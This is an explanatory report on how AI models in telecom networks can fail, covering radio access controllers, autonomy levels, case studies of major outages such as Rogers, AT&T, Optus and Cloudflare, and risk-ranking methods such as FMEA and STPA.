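# Assessing the Robustness of AI Models in Critical Telecommunications Networks

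## What does AI do inside a telecom network, and which functions are critical?

Telecom operators, the companies that run the networks carrying calls, messages and internet traffic, increasingly use machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. These models forecast traffic, aim antennas, switch equipment off in quiet hours, look for faults and block fraudulent calls. UKTIN's *Future Capability Paper*, written by a group of British telecom experts, traces the industry's use of AI back about a decade. Early applications were mostly in call centres and customer retention. AI became widespread in running the network itself only in recent years, and mistakes there are more serious because they can cut people off. Assessing the robustness of these models means finding out whether they still work in unfamiliar conditions or when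 somebody feeds them false data.

Operators automate because they don't have enough people to run their networks by hand. ETN's *Nokia ja Ericsson tiivistävät yhteistyötä autonomisissa verkoissa* cites an example from Jenny Lindqvist, an executive at the equipment maker Ericsson: in a full stadium of 75,000 people, some 8,000 network parameters need adjusting about 1,200 times a minute. Without automation, this would take around a hundred people. Ericsson sells the automation, but the general point is hard to dispute.

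### One call, end to end

Before a mobile phone in a moving car can call a landline, it has to register with the core network, the central systems that authenticate users, set up sessions and route calls and data. The core sends the phone a random number, the SIM card uses a secret key to compute a reply, and the core compares that reply with the one it computed from its own copy of the key.

When the driver dials, the phone requests capacity from a nearby base station. The base stations and their control software form the radio access network (RAN). *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (Groen, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) describes a modular design in which a base station has three parts. A radio unit transmits and receives, a distributed unit decides from moment to moment which phone may send, and a central unit manages the connection as a whole. Transport links, mostly optical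 fibre and microwave radio, carry the traffic to the core. There, one function sets up the session, another forwards the packets, and a call-control system works out where the dialled number belongs and passes the call to the landline operator. As the car moves, the RAN hands the connection from one cell (the area that one antenna serves) to the next, and the call drops if the handover comes too late.

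Management systems supervise all of this without carrying calls themselves. Operations support systems collect alarms, performance counters and configuration records, and let engineers or software change settings remotely. Open RAN, a design in which equipment from different makers works together over published interfaces, has its own management platform, called service management and orchestration (SMO). A single wrong setting sent from these systems can reach many base stations.

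### Where the models sit

Much of the new automation in the RAN runs on the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), the Open RAN platform for control applications. Applications called xApps act within about 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and those called rApps act over longer periods. Both receive live performance indicators from the base stations and send back control actions, such as giving certain phones priority or changing a distributed unit's policy for sharing out capacity (Groen et al.).

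The 5G core has its own analytics component, the network data analytics function (NWDAF), defined by 3GPP, the partnership that writes the mobile standards. It gathers load figures and event reports from other parts of the core and returns predictions or statistics about past activity, such as the expected load on a server or a warning that a device is behaving abnormally. Other core functions subscribe to this output and make any changes to the network themselves, for instance by choosing a server with a lower predicted load. Because they act automatically, a wrong prediction can redirect traffic without anyone having read it.

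The table gives the typical arrangement for each use; operators differ, above all in the last column.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Speed | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xApp, e.g. for sharing out radio capacity | Live measurements from base stations | Priorities, scheduling policies | 10 ms to 1 s | None per action; engineers set limits beforehand |
| rApp, e.g. for aiming antennas or steering traffic between cells | Performance counters, configuration data | New settings or policies | Over 1 s, often minutes or hours | Depends on the operator |
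| Energy saving | Traffic history and forecasts | Equipment to switch off or on | Minutes to hours | Usually none per action |
| NWDAF | Load figures and event reports from the core | Statistics and predictions | Seconds to hours | None; another core function uses the result |
| Fault detection and diagnosis | Alarms, counters, trouble tickets | Probable cause, proposed or completed repair | Seconds to minutes | Common before a repair |
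| Spam and fraud blocking | Calling patterns, a number's history, sometimes message text | Block, label or let through | Before the phone rings | None per call; customers complain afterwards |

xApps act too quickly for people to approve each decision, so engineers control them by setting limits in advance. A bad xApp decision may last only until the next one replaces it, though a faulty model can repeat the error. A bad rApp setting can stay in place for hours. In spam blocking, false alarms are the main difficulty, because a hospital that calls hundreds of patients in a morning can look like a fraudster.

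### Advice, action and the six levels of autonomy

O2 Telefónica in Germany uses a generative AI model to advise its engineers. The Network Operations Agent (NOA), which the operator built in-house, reads network data, suggests diagnostic steps and points to solutions from earlier cases, RCR Wireless News reports. Engineers can also ask it questions directly. A bad suggestion from NOA affects customers only if an engineer carries it out. That protection depends on engineers checking the suggestions, and O2 Telefónica wants to increase the share of trouble tickets that software handles without human involvement.

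In a closed loop, automation measures the network, decides what to do and acts without waiting for a person. *Architecting autonomy*, from the American operator Verizon, describes a closed-loop pilot in which software agents run around the clock, change configurations, reset network elements, and open a high-priority ticket when a person has to step in. Verizon says the pilot takes under two minutes from detection to repair, where engineers used to need hours, but it has not published the measurements behind that claim.

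Several arrangements fall between these two, and the industry grades them from 0 to 5. The version in ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024), the European publication of a 3GPP standard, divides the work into five kinds of task and assigns each to people, the system or both. "Awareness" here means collecting and preparing data, and "intent" means translating a goal into instructions and checking whether the network met it.

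| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Manual | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 Assisted | Both | Both | Human | Human | Human |
| 2 Preliminary | System | Both | Both | Human | Human |
| 3 Intermediate | System | System | Both | Both | Human |
| 4 Advanced | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 Full | System | System | System | System | System |

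Suppose a district has weak coverage. At Level 2, the software finds the weak spot and its cause, an engineer chooses a new antenna angle, and the software applies it. At Level 3, the software also chooses the angle, within rules the engineer wrote, so true closed-loop automation begins here. At Level 4, the engineer states only how good coverage should be, and the software also derives the rules.

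The scale has two gaps for risk assessment. Where people and the system share a task, ETSI leaves the pattern of sharing to the individual case, so "Level 3" does not indicate whether a person approves a given change before it takes effect. The levels also record only who does the work, not how well the system does it or how it behaves when something goes wrong. The standard gives a human-reviewed decision the highest authority at every level, but that helps only if somebody reviews the decision in time.

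### Which functions are critical

A network function is critical if its loss stops or seriously degrades service for many users or for emergency calls. Authentication is one example. If it fails, phones across a whole country may be unable to register even though every base station is working. Routing is also critical, because calls and packets cannot reach their destinations without it.

Emergency calls appear separately in the definition because there are so few of them. A fault that blocks only those calls can kill people while barely changing overall traffic statistics. The network has to recognise the emergency number and deliver the call to the right answering centre for the caller's location, so the process can fail at several points.

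Other infrastructure depends on the network too. Grid companies use telecom links to monitor and switch substations, railway controllers use them to talk to drivers, and card terminals use them to reach the bank. *Uniform standards, regulatory support key to zero-touch telecom networks* (Samant, 2026) quotes U K Srivastava of the Indian operator Reliance Jio as saying, "Every sector depends on telecom." A link to a substation may matter to everyone the substation supplies, even if it serves no ordinary subscribers.

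How critical a model is depends far more on the function it can affect than on the type of model. An energy-saving model that switches off one of six overlapping city cells at night risks slower downloads. The same model controlling the only cell in a valley could leave people there unable to call an ambulance. Operators' plans for automation extend to critical functions, and Verizon aims for Level 4 in "critical segments" of its core.

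### Why 99% accuracy is not robustness

Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its required performance when inputs or conditions differ from those it was built on. Average accuracy measures how often a model was right over a test period, with a quiet night counting as much as the night of a flood.

An invented example shows how a highly accurate model can still fail when a cell needs extra capacity. The cell has a second carrier, an extra block of frequencies that adds capacity. Every hour, a model predicts whether the cell will need it, and if the prediction is "no", the network switches the carrier off to save power. Suppose the cell needs the second carrier in 88 of the year's 8,760 hours, such as during storms, a big match or an evening railway closure. A model that has learned nothing and always predicts "no" would be right in the other 8,672 hours, or 99% of the time, but the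 carrier would be off in all 88 hours when the cell needed it.

The 99% figure counts every hour equally, regardless of what is at stake. If the area produces one emergency call in an ordinary hour and twenty in each of the 88 bad hours, then 1% of the hours contain about 17% of the emergency calls (1,760 of 10,432).

A 99% accuracy score also doesn't show whether errors cluster. If a city has 1,000 such cells, a second model that scores 99% but makes its mistakes at random gets about ten cells wrong in a typical hour. Most of these errors only leave an unneeded carrier running, and neighbouring cells can absorb much of the effect of the rest. The first model, with the same score, gets all 1,000 cells wrong at once if the storm covers the city.

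Real performance data can have the same bias. Verizon concedes that traditional network indicators "tend to skew toward highly favorable conditions" and do not always capture what customers experience locally. A model trained and tested on those indicators may look better than it is.

A vulnerability is a weakness through which a fault or an attacker can cause a failure. The storm example contains one, even though it involves no attacker and no bug in the code. Robustness therefore differs from ordinary software security, which is about whether an outsider can read, alter or stop a system. Such security is still necessary. Groen and colleagues tested encryption on the interface between base stations and the faster RIC and found that it added at most 50 microseconds of processing delay per packet, though it used considerable computing power. But encryption protects a measurement only on its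 way to the model and does not ensure that the measurement is true. The same researchers describe a phone that deliberately reports poor throughput despite having a good connection. Its report can arrive intact, from a genuine subscriber, over a secure link, and a model that learns from enough such reports will make bad decisions.

### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

On 3 November 2026, Ericsson and Verizon announced that Verizon would roll out Ericsson's RIC across its national network before the end of the year. RTTNews' *Ericsson, Verizon To Deploy AI-native Network Automation* (2026) confirms the date. Verizon had already put Samsung's energy-saving application on a Qualcomm RIC in its commercial network. The new platform hosts rApps, so the rollout concerns the slower of the two RIC loops. One application, which Verizon wrote, moves home-internet devices from 4G to 5G without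 manual work on failed handovers. Others that detect and explain anomalies in cells are still to come.

The joint release, published in full in Investing News Network's *Verizon and Ericsson partner to transform AI-native Autonomous Networks*, attributes gains of up to 8.9% in download throughput and up to 8% in upload throughput to "fully autonomous, 24/7 closed-loop" applications. These are the best results, and the release doesn't give the average, the number of sites or how often an application made service worse. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) repeats the announcement and adds no measurements. The rollout is good evidence that a large operator trusts closed loops enough to deploy them nationwide, but it isn't evidence for or against their robustness.

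Even precise company figures deserve some caution. T-Mobile's network automatically adjusts antennas to fill the gap when nearby sites fail. In Reuters' *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*, the company's technology chief said the network restored coverage to about 66% of customers within an hour and 90% within eight hours during a January storm. EconoTimes' *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks* (2026) says T-Mobile has also reported 68% and 98% for what should be the same recovery.

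Outside validation is narrow in scope. *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) reports that TM Forum, an industry association with its own 0-to-5 scale, had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators by June 2026. Each covers one kind of work in one part of a network. Australia's NBN Co earned Level 4 for handling a single weather effect that bends radio signals in its fixed wireless service. *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (Voice&Data, 2026) reports that Digital Nasional Berhad earned it for three of five categories of radio fault, which by the operator's own count make up 98% of daily incidents. A count of incidents has the same flaw as a count of hours, because the remaining 2% could include the worst ones.

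Whole networks are much less automated. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, and only 21% of respondents to its survey put themselves at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. AT&T's technology chief told Reuters that handing over entire networks is still "years away". In *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS*, the analyst Michelle Lam (2026) finds that many operators have trials that look convincing under controlled conditions but cannot progress to the live network. In TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*, James Crawshaw of the research firm Omdia says that only a small number of vendors have rApps in production, although he was also praising Ericsson's product.

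People also continue to handle the hard cases. NBN Co's validated system works without human intervention only "in the standard operational flow". Telecoms Tech News cites findings from the research firm TeckNexus that none of the 50 operators it follows had removed the human reviewer from exceptions. The 88 bad hours in the example above would all be exceptions, provided that a person or a system recognises them as such when they begin.

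## How can a model's error become a network outage?

Most wrong predictions in a network, such as one that leaves an unneeded carrier running, do little harm. An error becomes an outage when software acts on it, the effect is more than neighbouring equipment can absorb, and nobody notices in time. The outage then lasts until the network recovers, which can take far longer than removing the original fault.

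Suppose the model from the earlier storm example switches off the second carriers of 40 neighbouring cells on a busy evening. Phones crowd onto the remaining carriers. Those that can't get through keep retrying and look for nearby cells, which fill up too. No alarm sounds in the control room, because switching carriers off in the evening is planned. Forty minutes later, after customers complain, an engineer turns the carriers back on. By then thousands of phones are trying to reconnect at once, and their requests slow down the systems that admit them.

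### How a model goes wrong

Even a sound model gives wrong answers when its input data are stale or missing. If a base station's traffic counter stops reporting, the software has to substitute a value. If it repeats the last one, it may still be using a 3 a.m. reading to manage the cell during the morning rush. Substituting zero is worse, because a busy cell then looks empty and an energy-saving application may switch it off.

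Drift, a gradual change in the live data, gives less warning because each day looks much like the one before. For example, a model trained once might reserve 20% more capacity than it expects a district to need. If a new housing estate then makes traffic grow by 1.5% a month, the reserve will be gone after a little over a year. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) counts this kind of gradual decline among the AI failures that existing laws tend to miss, because those laws focus on cyberattacks, data breaches and severe disruption.

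A model can also cut people off by doing exactly what its designers asked, if they chose the objective badly. For example, an application might maximise average download speed in a cell with ten phones. Under the current antenna angle, nine phones get 20 megabits per second and one at the edge of the cell gets 2, so the average is 18.2. A different angle gives the nine phones 22 and the tenth nothing. This raises the average to 19.8, so the application picks the new angle. If the counters record only connected phones, the tenth phone is left out and the measured average is 22.

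Two applications can each work correctly and still harm the network. Suppose two radio carriers of equal capacity serve the same area. An energy-saving application switches one off when both are less than 45% full, and a capacity application, perhaps from another supplier, switches it back on when the remaining carrier is more than 75% full. If total traffic is 80% of one carrier's capacity, both carriers run at 40%, so the energy-saving application turns one off. The load on the other jumps to 80%, the capacity application turns the second carrier back on, and the cycle repeats. Each switch forces phones to change carriers, and some connections may drop.

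This loop occurs whenever total traffic is between 75% (the switch-on threshold) and 90% (twice the switch-off threshold) of one carrier's capacity. Engineers who know both thresholds can remove the loop by setting the switch-off threshold to no more than half the switch-on threshold, here 37.5%, with some margin for fluctuating traffic. A learned model may not have an explicit threshold, and the conflict may then appear only when the two applications run together.

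Feedback arises when a model's actions change the data it later receives. If an area needs 100 units of capacity and the model leaves only 60 switched on, the counters record at most 60 units of traffic and omit the downloads that people gave up on. After retraining on those figures, the model learns that 60 units are enough and keeps the rest switched off. Its forecasts will look accurate because traffic can't exceed them.

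Feedback can also make an otherwise correct prediction false. If the NWDAF, the 5G core's analytics component, predicts that server A will be quiet and every function that uses the forecast sends its traffic there, A becomes overloaded. The next forecast then shows server B as the quieter one, so the functions redirect their traffic to B and overload it instead.

### One fault everywhere at once

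Operators duplicate critical functions, assuming that both copies will rarely fail together. If each of two sites fails on one day in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. But failures aren't independent when both sites run the same model on similar data, because an input that causes an error at one will probably cause an error at the other. This is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate components fail for the same reason.

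Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate the effect, the beta-factor model. If *p* is the chance that one site fails and *β* is the share of its failures that also hit the other site, the chance of losing both is about

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

Even if only a tenth of failures are shared, this gives 0.000101, or about one day in 10,000, which is about a hundred times the risk with independent sites. For two copies of one model, *β* may be much higher than a tenth, and a third copy wouldn't help much.

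An outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 shows how quickly one fault can reach every site. Cloudflare, which isn't a telecom operator, runs a network of servers between websites and their visitors to speed up pages and filter out attacks. The outage came from a fault in a file that fed its model, not from the model's predictions.

The model scores every request on whether it seems to come from a person or a bot (an automated program). It depends on a feature file that lists the traits it uses. A database query generates a new version of this file every fiveminutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network. Cloudflare (2025) traced the cause of the outage in a report dated the same day.

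At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The change exposed a second set of tables to the query, and because the query didn't specify which set to use, it returned duplicate features. The proxy software, which handles customers' traffic, reserved memory for at most 200 features. It normally used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. (Cloudflare says the file doubled, but doubling 60 features would not bring the total above 200.) The code couldn't handle an oversized file, so it crashed, and visitors got error pages instead of websites. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, confirms that failures began at about 11:30 and that the servers, not the connections to them, were at fault.

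Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which kept running but gave all traffic a default bot score of zero. Those who used the score to block bots also blocked real visitors, as they would have if the model had wrongly classified those visitors as bots.

An automated test caught the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline, but finding the cause took much longer. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so the file, which was regenerated every five minutes, could come out good or bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted elsewhere, happened to go down too, adding to the suspicion. The team stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and replaced the bad one with an earlier version, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. The last services recovered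 at 17:06, after a backlog of login attempts had overloaded the customer dashboard.

Cloudflare distributes the file this quickly because attackers keep changing their tactics. Updating the database gradually gave no protection, because each bad file went out to the whole network. A telecom operator that pushes new inputs or a retrained model to all its sites at once has the same weakness, however good the model's predictions are.

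### What three telecom outages reveal about spread and recovery

People, not models, made the errors behind three large telecom outages since 2022. These outages are still useful evidence because a network reacts to a wrong setting in much the same way whether a person or a model entered it, though they can't show how often models make such errors.

The main source on the Rogers outage in Canada is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator. The American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), investigated the AT&T Mobility outage and reported its findings in *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*. Optus commissioned an independent review of its outage in Australia from Kerry Schott, a former director of NBN Co.

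A situation report from Australia's Department of Infrastructure, written six days after the Optus outage, counted 624 affected emergency calls in South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory, plus two in New South Wales. According to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*, the Schott review found that around 75% of the more than 600 calls failed. The Australian regulator, ACMA (2026), has since taken Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of two separate legal duties, so that figure shouldn't be read as the number of callers.

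| Outage | Trigger | Duration | Reach | What delayed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, 8 July 2022 | Staff deleted a filter, and a flood of routing data crashed the core | About 26 hours | More than 12 million customers | Engineers lost remote access and took about 14 hours to find the cause |
| AT&T Mobility, 22 February 2024 | An employee installed a wrongly configured network element | At least 12 hours | More than 125 million devices; 92 million calls blocked, 25,000 emergency calls prevented | All phones tried to re-register at once |
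| Optus, 18 September 2025 | Engineers isolated a firewall for an upgrade without rerouting calls | 10 to 14 hours | Around 75% of more than 600 emergency calls failed | Missed warning signs and poor escalation |

At Rogers, the routers that had lost their filter automatically passed a flood of routing data to the core routers, which had no limit on how much they would accept. The core routers crashed within minutes, cutting off mobile, home and business services because they all shared one core. Cloudflare's software did have a limit, but it crashed on reaching it. A limit only helps if the software then responds safely, such as by continuing to use the previous data.

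Three minutes after the faulty element went into service, AT&T's network automatically entered "protect mode", which is meant to keep a fault from spreading, and disconnected every device from voice and 5G data. The FCC concludes that proper controls on the next element downstream would have prevented the outage. Automatic protective actions therefore need as much testing as a model's ordinary actions, since they can cut off far more people than the original fault would have.

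Checks before the change failed in all three cases. Rogers had divided its upgrade into seven phases and initially rated it as high risk. An algorithm that took earlier successes into account then lowered the rating, and by the sixth phase it was "Low", so staff didn't need higher approval or a laboratory test. Xona Partners describe it only as a risk assessment algorithm, and it may have been just a formula. But a learned model could easily make the same mistake of relying on five successful changes, which are weak evidence about a sixth that removes a safety filter.

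Optus had also rated its upgrade as low risk, according to Lynch in *Schott review details chain of failures behind Optus September outage*. The company gave its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions, RNZ (2025) reports, and Nokia's engineers chose a procedure that left out the rerouting. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the review, mentions three Nokia engineers who reviewed the chosen method, but their review didn't prevent the omission. At AT&T, the required peer review never took place. An operator that relies on human approval to stop a model's errors needs evidence that its reviewers find them.

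Lost emergency calls can be hard to detect from outside the failing network, because the answering centre has no record of calls that never reach it. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra, the rival operator that answers Australia's emergency calls, noticed nothing unusual in its monitoring during the Optus outage.

Rogers knew that its network had failed but not why. Engineers couldn't reach the routers remotely because remote access ran through the core that had crashed. Staff phones were also on the Rogers network, so the company had to send out SIM cards from other operators. Xona Partners found that engineers had made several changes that night, which made it hard to decide which one to reverse. At first they concentrated on the core routers that had crashed and overlooked the distribution routers that were flooding them. If several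 models were changing settings every few minutes, engineers would have many more changes to check and would need a reliable record of which application had made each one.

AT&T reversed its faulty change in about two hours, but full service took at least ten more because all the disconnected phones tried to register at the same time. Registering 125 million devices at an assumed 10,000 a second would take about three and a half hours even if every attempt succeeded, and failed attempts lead to retries. Rogers had learned from an earlier outage, in April 2021, to reconnect phones gradually, and its registration systems handled the load better. A model that switches large numbers of cells off and on could cause a similar but smaller surge of registration attempts.

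Emergency calls have an additional safeguard, because a phone that can't use its own network can often place the call through another operator's. At Rogers, the base stations kept transmitting after the core failed, so phones didn't automatically switch to another network. Phones also failed to switch during the Optus outage, a failure that Schott called "most troubling" and possibly industry-wide. In the United States, phones attached to AT&T's towers couldn't reach 911, while AT&T customers whose phones had connected to another carrier could.

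For emergency callers, a partial failure can therefore be worse than a complete one, and an AI error that breaks a core function but leaves the base stations on air could cause the same problem. Early reports linked the Optus outage to four deaths, according to Information Age, while Newell reports two in *Optus triple-0 failure*.

### Has a model's decision caused a telecom outage?

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a model's error causing a network outage. In the closest case, the Rogers risk rating, the algorithm only removed checks on a change that people had designed and carried out.

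Public records are too sparse to establish how a model's error becomes a network outage. Agarwal and Nene say that operators are often reluctant to disclose AI incidents, for commercial reasons and to protect their reputation. General collections such as the AI Incident Database cannot legally compel reports and lack the detail needed to analyse a telecom failure. Agarwal and Nene's own examples are largely of possible failures, such as an anti-spam system at the Indian operator Bharti Airtel blocking legitimate messages. *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared laws in ten countries and found that telecom rules take little account of AI.

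None of this shows that operators are hiding outages. There may have been few, since most networks are only partly automated and people still handle the exceptions. Operators would also find it hard to conceal a nationwide failure, although they might be able to conceal its cause.

Smaller failures could go unrecorded more easily. One of the FCC's reporting thresholds for mobile outages is 900,000 potentially affected user-minutes, if the outage lasts at least half an hour. A rural cell failure that leaves 500 people without service for ten hours accounts for only 300,000. Even when an operator files a report, it may omit the model's part in the outage. If an rApp sends out a bad antenna setting, an investigator could reasonably record a configuration error, which is also how the FCC describes the cause of the AT&T outage.

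Fear of punishment may also discourage candour. Surfing Complexity criticises the Schott review for listing engineers' mistakes when the tech industry at least claims to investigate incidents without assigning blame. On the day Optus published the review, the company's chairman spoke of financial penalties and "termination in appropriate cases". An engineer who had trusted a model's bad advice would have little reason to say so.

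Even a true count of zero outages would mean little without the number of changes that models had made. If an operator recorded 10,000 comparable automated changes without an outage, the rule of three, a standard statistical shortcut, would put the true outage rate below about 3 per 10,000 changes with 95% confidence. A system that makes 1,000 changes a day could therefore still cause an outage every three or four days.

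## How does an operator decide which models need the closest assessment?

An operator with dozens of models can't test them all thoroughly, so its engineers first have to work out how much damage each one could do. They need to list every model, roughly rank the models by possible harm, and analyze the highest-ranked ones in detail.

### Finding every model

It is safer to start an inventory of models from the commands that can change the network, such as switching off a cell or blocking a number, than from a list of the company's own AI projects. Engineers trace which software can send each command and ask the supplier whether that software contains a learned model. This can find models that a project list misses because they arrived inside purchased equipment. A supplier can also replace a fixed rule with a learned model in a routine upgrade, without changing the product's name. Models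 that only make predictions, such as those behind the NWDAF, also belong in the inventory if other software acts on their output.

A list of the applications on an operator's RIC can miss models that run elsewhere in the network. For example, the list would include an rApp that chooses which cells to put to sleep to save energy. But in *Kairos* (2025), a research design for energy saving, the distributed unit sends the sleep and wake-up commands to the radio unit, and the list would miss a model inside the distributed unit.

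Shared components are another reason to look inside products. Catalan-Cid, Aleixendri and colleagues (2026), in *ONDT*, describe a growing market for RIC applications, including repositories through which developers share models and datasets. Two suppliers could therefore sell the same model under different names, and both products could fail for the same reason. Each inventory entry should record:

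- the supplier and exact version
- the model's inputs and the commands it can send
- whether it keeps learning after installation
- who can switch it off
- any model or data source it shares with other entries

### Sorting models by possible harm

Five properties determine how much harm a model could do. The table compares an rApp that puts lightly loaded cells to sleep with an assistant that suggests repairs to engineers.

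| Property | Cell-sleep rApp | Repair assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to act | Acts without approval | Advises; an engineer acts |
| Users at risk | Everyone served by the cells it controls | Everyone the suggested repair could affect |
| Speed of harm | Minutes | Depends on how soon the engineer acts |
| Reversibility | The cell can wake; a missed emergency call is final | Depends on the repair |
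| Fallback | Keep all cells awake | Engineers diagnose faults themselves |

The number of users should include those at every site where the model runs, because copies of one model can fail together. The operator should compare how fast a model can cause harm with how fast people can respond. If staff need 20 minutes to notice a problem and 10 to fix it, they can't prevent harm that occurs within half an hour. The effects of a command may continue after it is reversed, as AT&T found when phones on its network took hours to reconnect. A fallback should lower a model's class only if the operator has tested the fallback and it doesn't depend on the same data as the model.

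A model should go in the top class if it could stop a critical function, directly or through other software, before anyone could step in. This rule is better than averaging the five answers, because four reassuring answers could offset an alarming one. A good track record shouldn't lower the class, since relying on one led Rogers to rate its upgrade as low risk.

Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems such as emergency stops, has a classification of its own. It appears in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives an example scheme with four main usage levels:

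- **A:** the AI is part of a working safety system.
- **B:** engineers use the AI only while developing the safety system.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it.
- **D:** the AI is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function.

If the safety function is keeping emergency calls available, the cell-sleep rApp is at level C. Reliably blocking it from switching off any cell needed for coverage could move it to level D, the only level at which the scheme allows a model to keep learning during operation.

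A second scale classifies the technology. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report came out. Deep-learning models usually fall into Class II or III.

TR 5469 also cautions that human supervision can add risks. In its example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an autonomous car because the car seems to be driving too carefully. Having a person make the final decision is therefore not enough to put the repair assistant in the lowest class.

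The scheme doesn't account for how many people a failure affects, so a telecom operator can't use it alone. It also isn't binding. The certification company Nemko explains in *ISO/IEC TR 5469* that the ISO/IEC report offers guidance, not requirements. A successor, the TS 22440 series, is to include both guidance and requirements. The part containing requirements, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, became a formal project in May 2024.

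### Checking each component, and the trouble with risk scores

Cell-sleep applications exist because the radio network accounts for more than half of a wireless network's energy use, according to *Energy Saving in 6G O-RAN Using DQN-based xApp* (2024). Catalan-Cid and colleagues ran one such application, an rApp, on emulated equipment with 72 hours of traffic based on an operator's data. Each of the three sites had coverage cells that stayed on and a capacity cell that could sleep. A model used recent load to decide when to switch the capacity cell off, and the rApp switched it back on when users' measured throughput missed the target too often. The experiment was meant to show that the test environment worked, not that the rApp was safe.

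Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines such a system component by component. Engineers list how each part could fail and what would follow, then rate each failure's severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. A high detection rating means the failure is hard to notice. Teams often multiply the three ratings and deal with the highest scores first. The ratings below are invented.

| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score |
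|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell database | Lists a hospital's only cell as a spare | No mobile service in the hospital | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Forecasting model | Slightly underestimates evening traffic | Slow downloads | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |
| Command link | Loses a wake-up message | Congestion until the next message | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |

The first two failures have the same score, although one may lead to deaths and the other makes videos buffer. The ratings only rank failures. A severity of 9 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily three times as bad, so the product of the ratings has no clear meaning. Multiplying the measured values of a failure's probability and the number of emergency calls it loses would make sense, because those are real quantities.

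Improvements can also distort the ranking. If the operator adds an alarm and lowers the hospital's detection rating from 5 to 3, its score drops to 54, well below the score for slow downloads, even though the alarm doesn't keep the cell awake. Ratings for rare events are also often little more than guesses, and raising the occurrence rating from 2 to 3 would take the original score from 90 to 135. Operators should rank failures by severity first and require a safeguard for anything that could block emergency calls. They can then use occurrence and detection to prioritize among failures of similar severity.

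FMEA can cover training as well as equipment. TR 5469 suggests using it to find bias and other limitations in the training process before deployment. For the cell-sleep model, one such limitation would be training data that includes no disasters.

The main weakness of FMEA is that it can overlook accidents in which every component works as designed. Thomas (2018) gives the example of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that crashed in Warsaw in 1993. To detect that the plane had landed, the braking logic relied on 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In a crosswind, the plane touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The software worked as designed, but reverse thrust didn't engage for nine seconds, and two people died.

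### Looking for unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the subject of the *STPA Handbook* by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, starts from commands instead of component failures. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, identify unsafe commands, and work out how each could come about. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

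- The controller fails to send it when needed.
- The controller sends it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

For the cell-sleep rApp, the main loss to prevent is someone being unable to make an emergency call. The map has to include everything and everyone else controlling the same cells, such as a capacity application and maintenance staff. The table shows three unsafe actions. Its numerical limits are illustrative, and each operator has to set its own.

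| Unsafe action | Possible causes | Effect | How to detect it | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a cell to sleep when it alone covers a hospital | Outdated database; a neighbouring cell is down for repairs | No service in parts of the building | Test phone in the hospital; the sleeping cell itself reports no failed calls | Zero sleep commands to protected cells, including when the database is wrong or a neighbour fails |
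| Wakes cells too late after a disaster | Slow or missing counters; no similar event in the training data | Emergency callers can't get through | Failed connection attempts at the cells still awake | All sleeping cells with adequate power carry traffic within 3 minutes of a surge or loss of data |
| Puts neighbouring cells to sleep together | Separate decisions based on the same old load figures | The remaining cells overload | Combined load across the neighbourhood | No sleep command may push a remaining cell above 75% of its capacity, counting all commands already sent |

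The third action shows how analyzing components separately can miss an overload. Suppose four overlapping cells of equal capacity each run at 30%. Any one of them can safely sleep, because the other three have room for its traffic. But if the rApp checks each cell separately and puts three to sleep at once, the fourth has to carry 120% of its capacity, even though every input was accurate and every individual calculation was correct. Under the 75% limit, at least two cells must stay awake, at 60% each.

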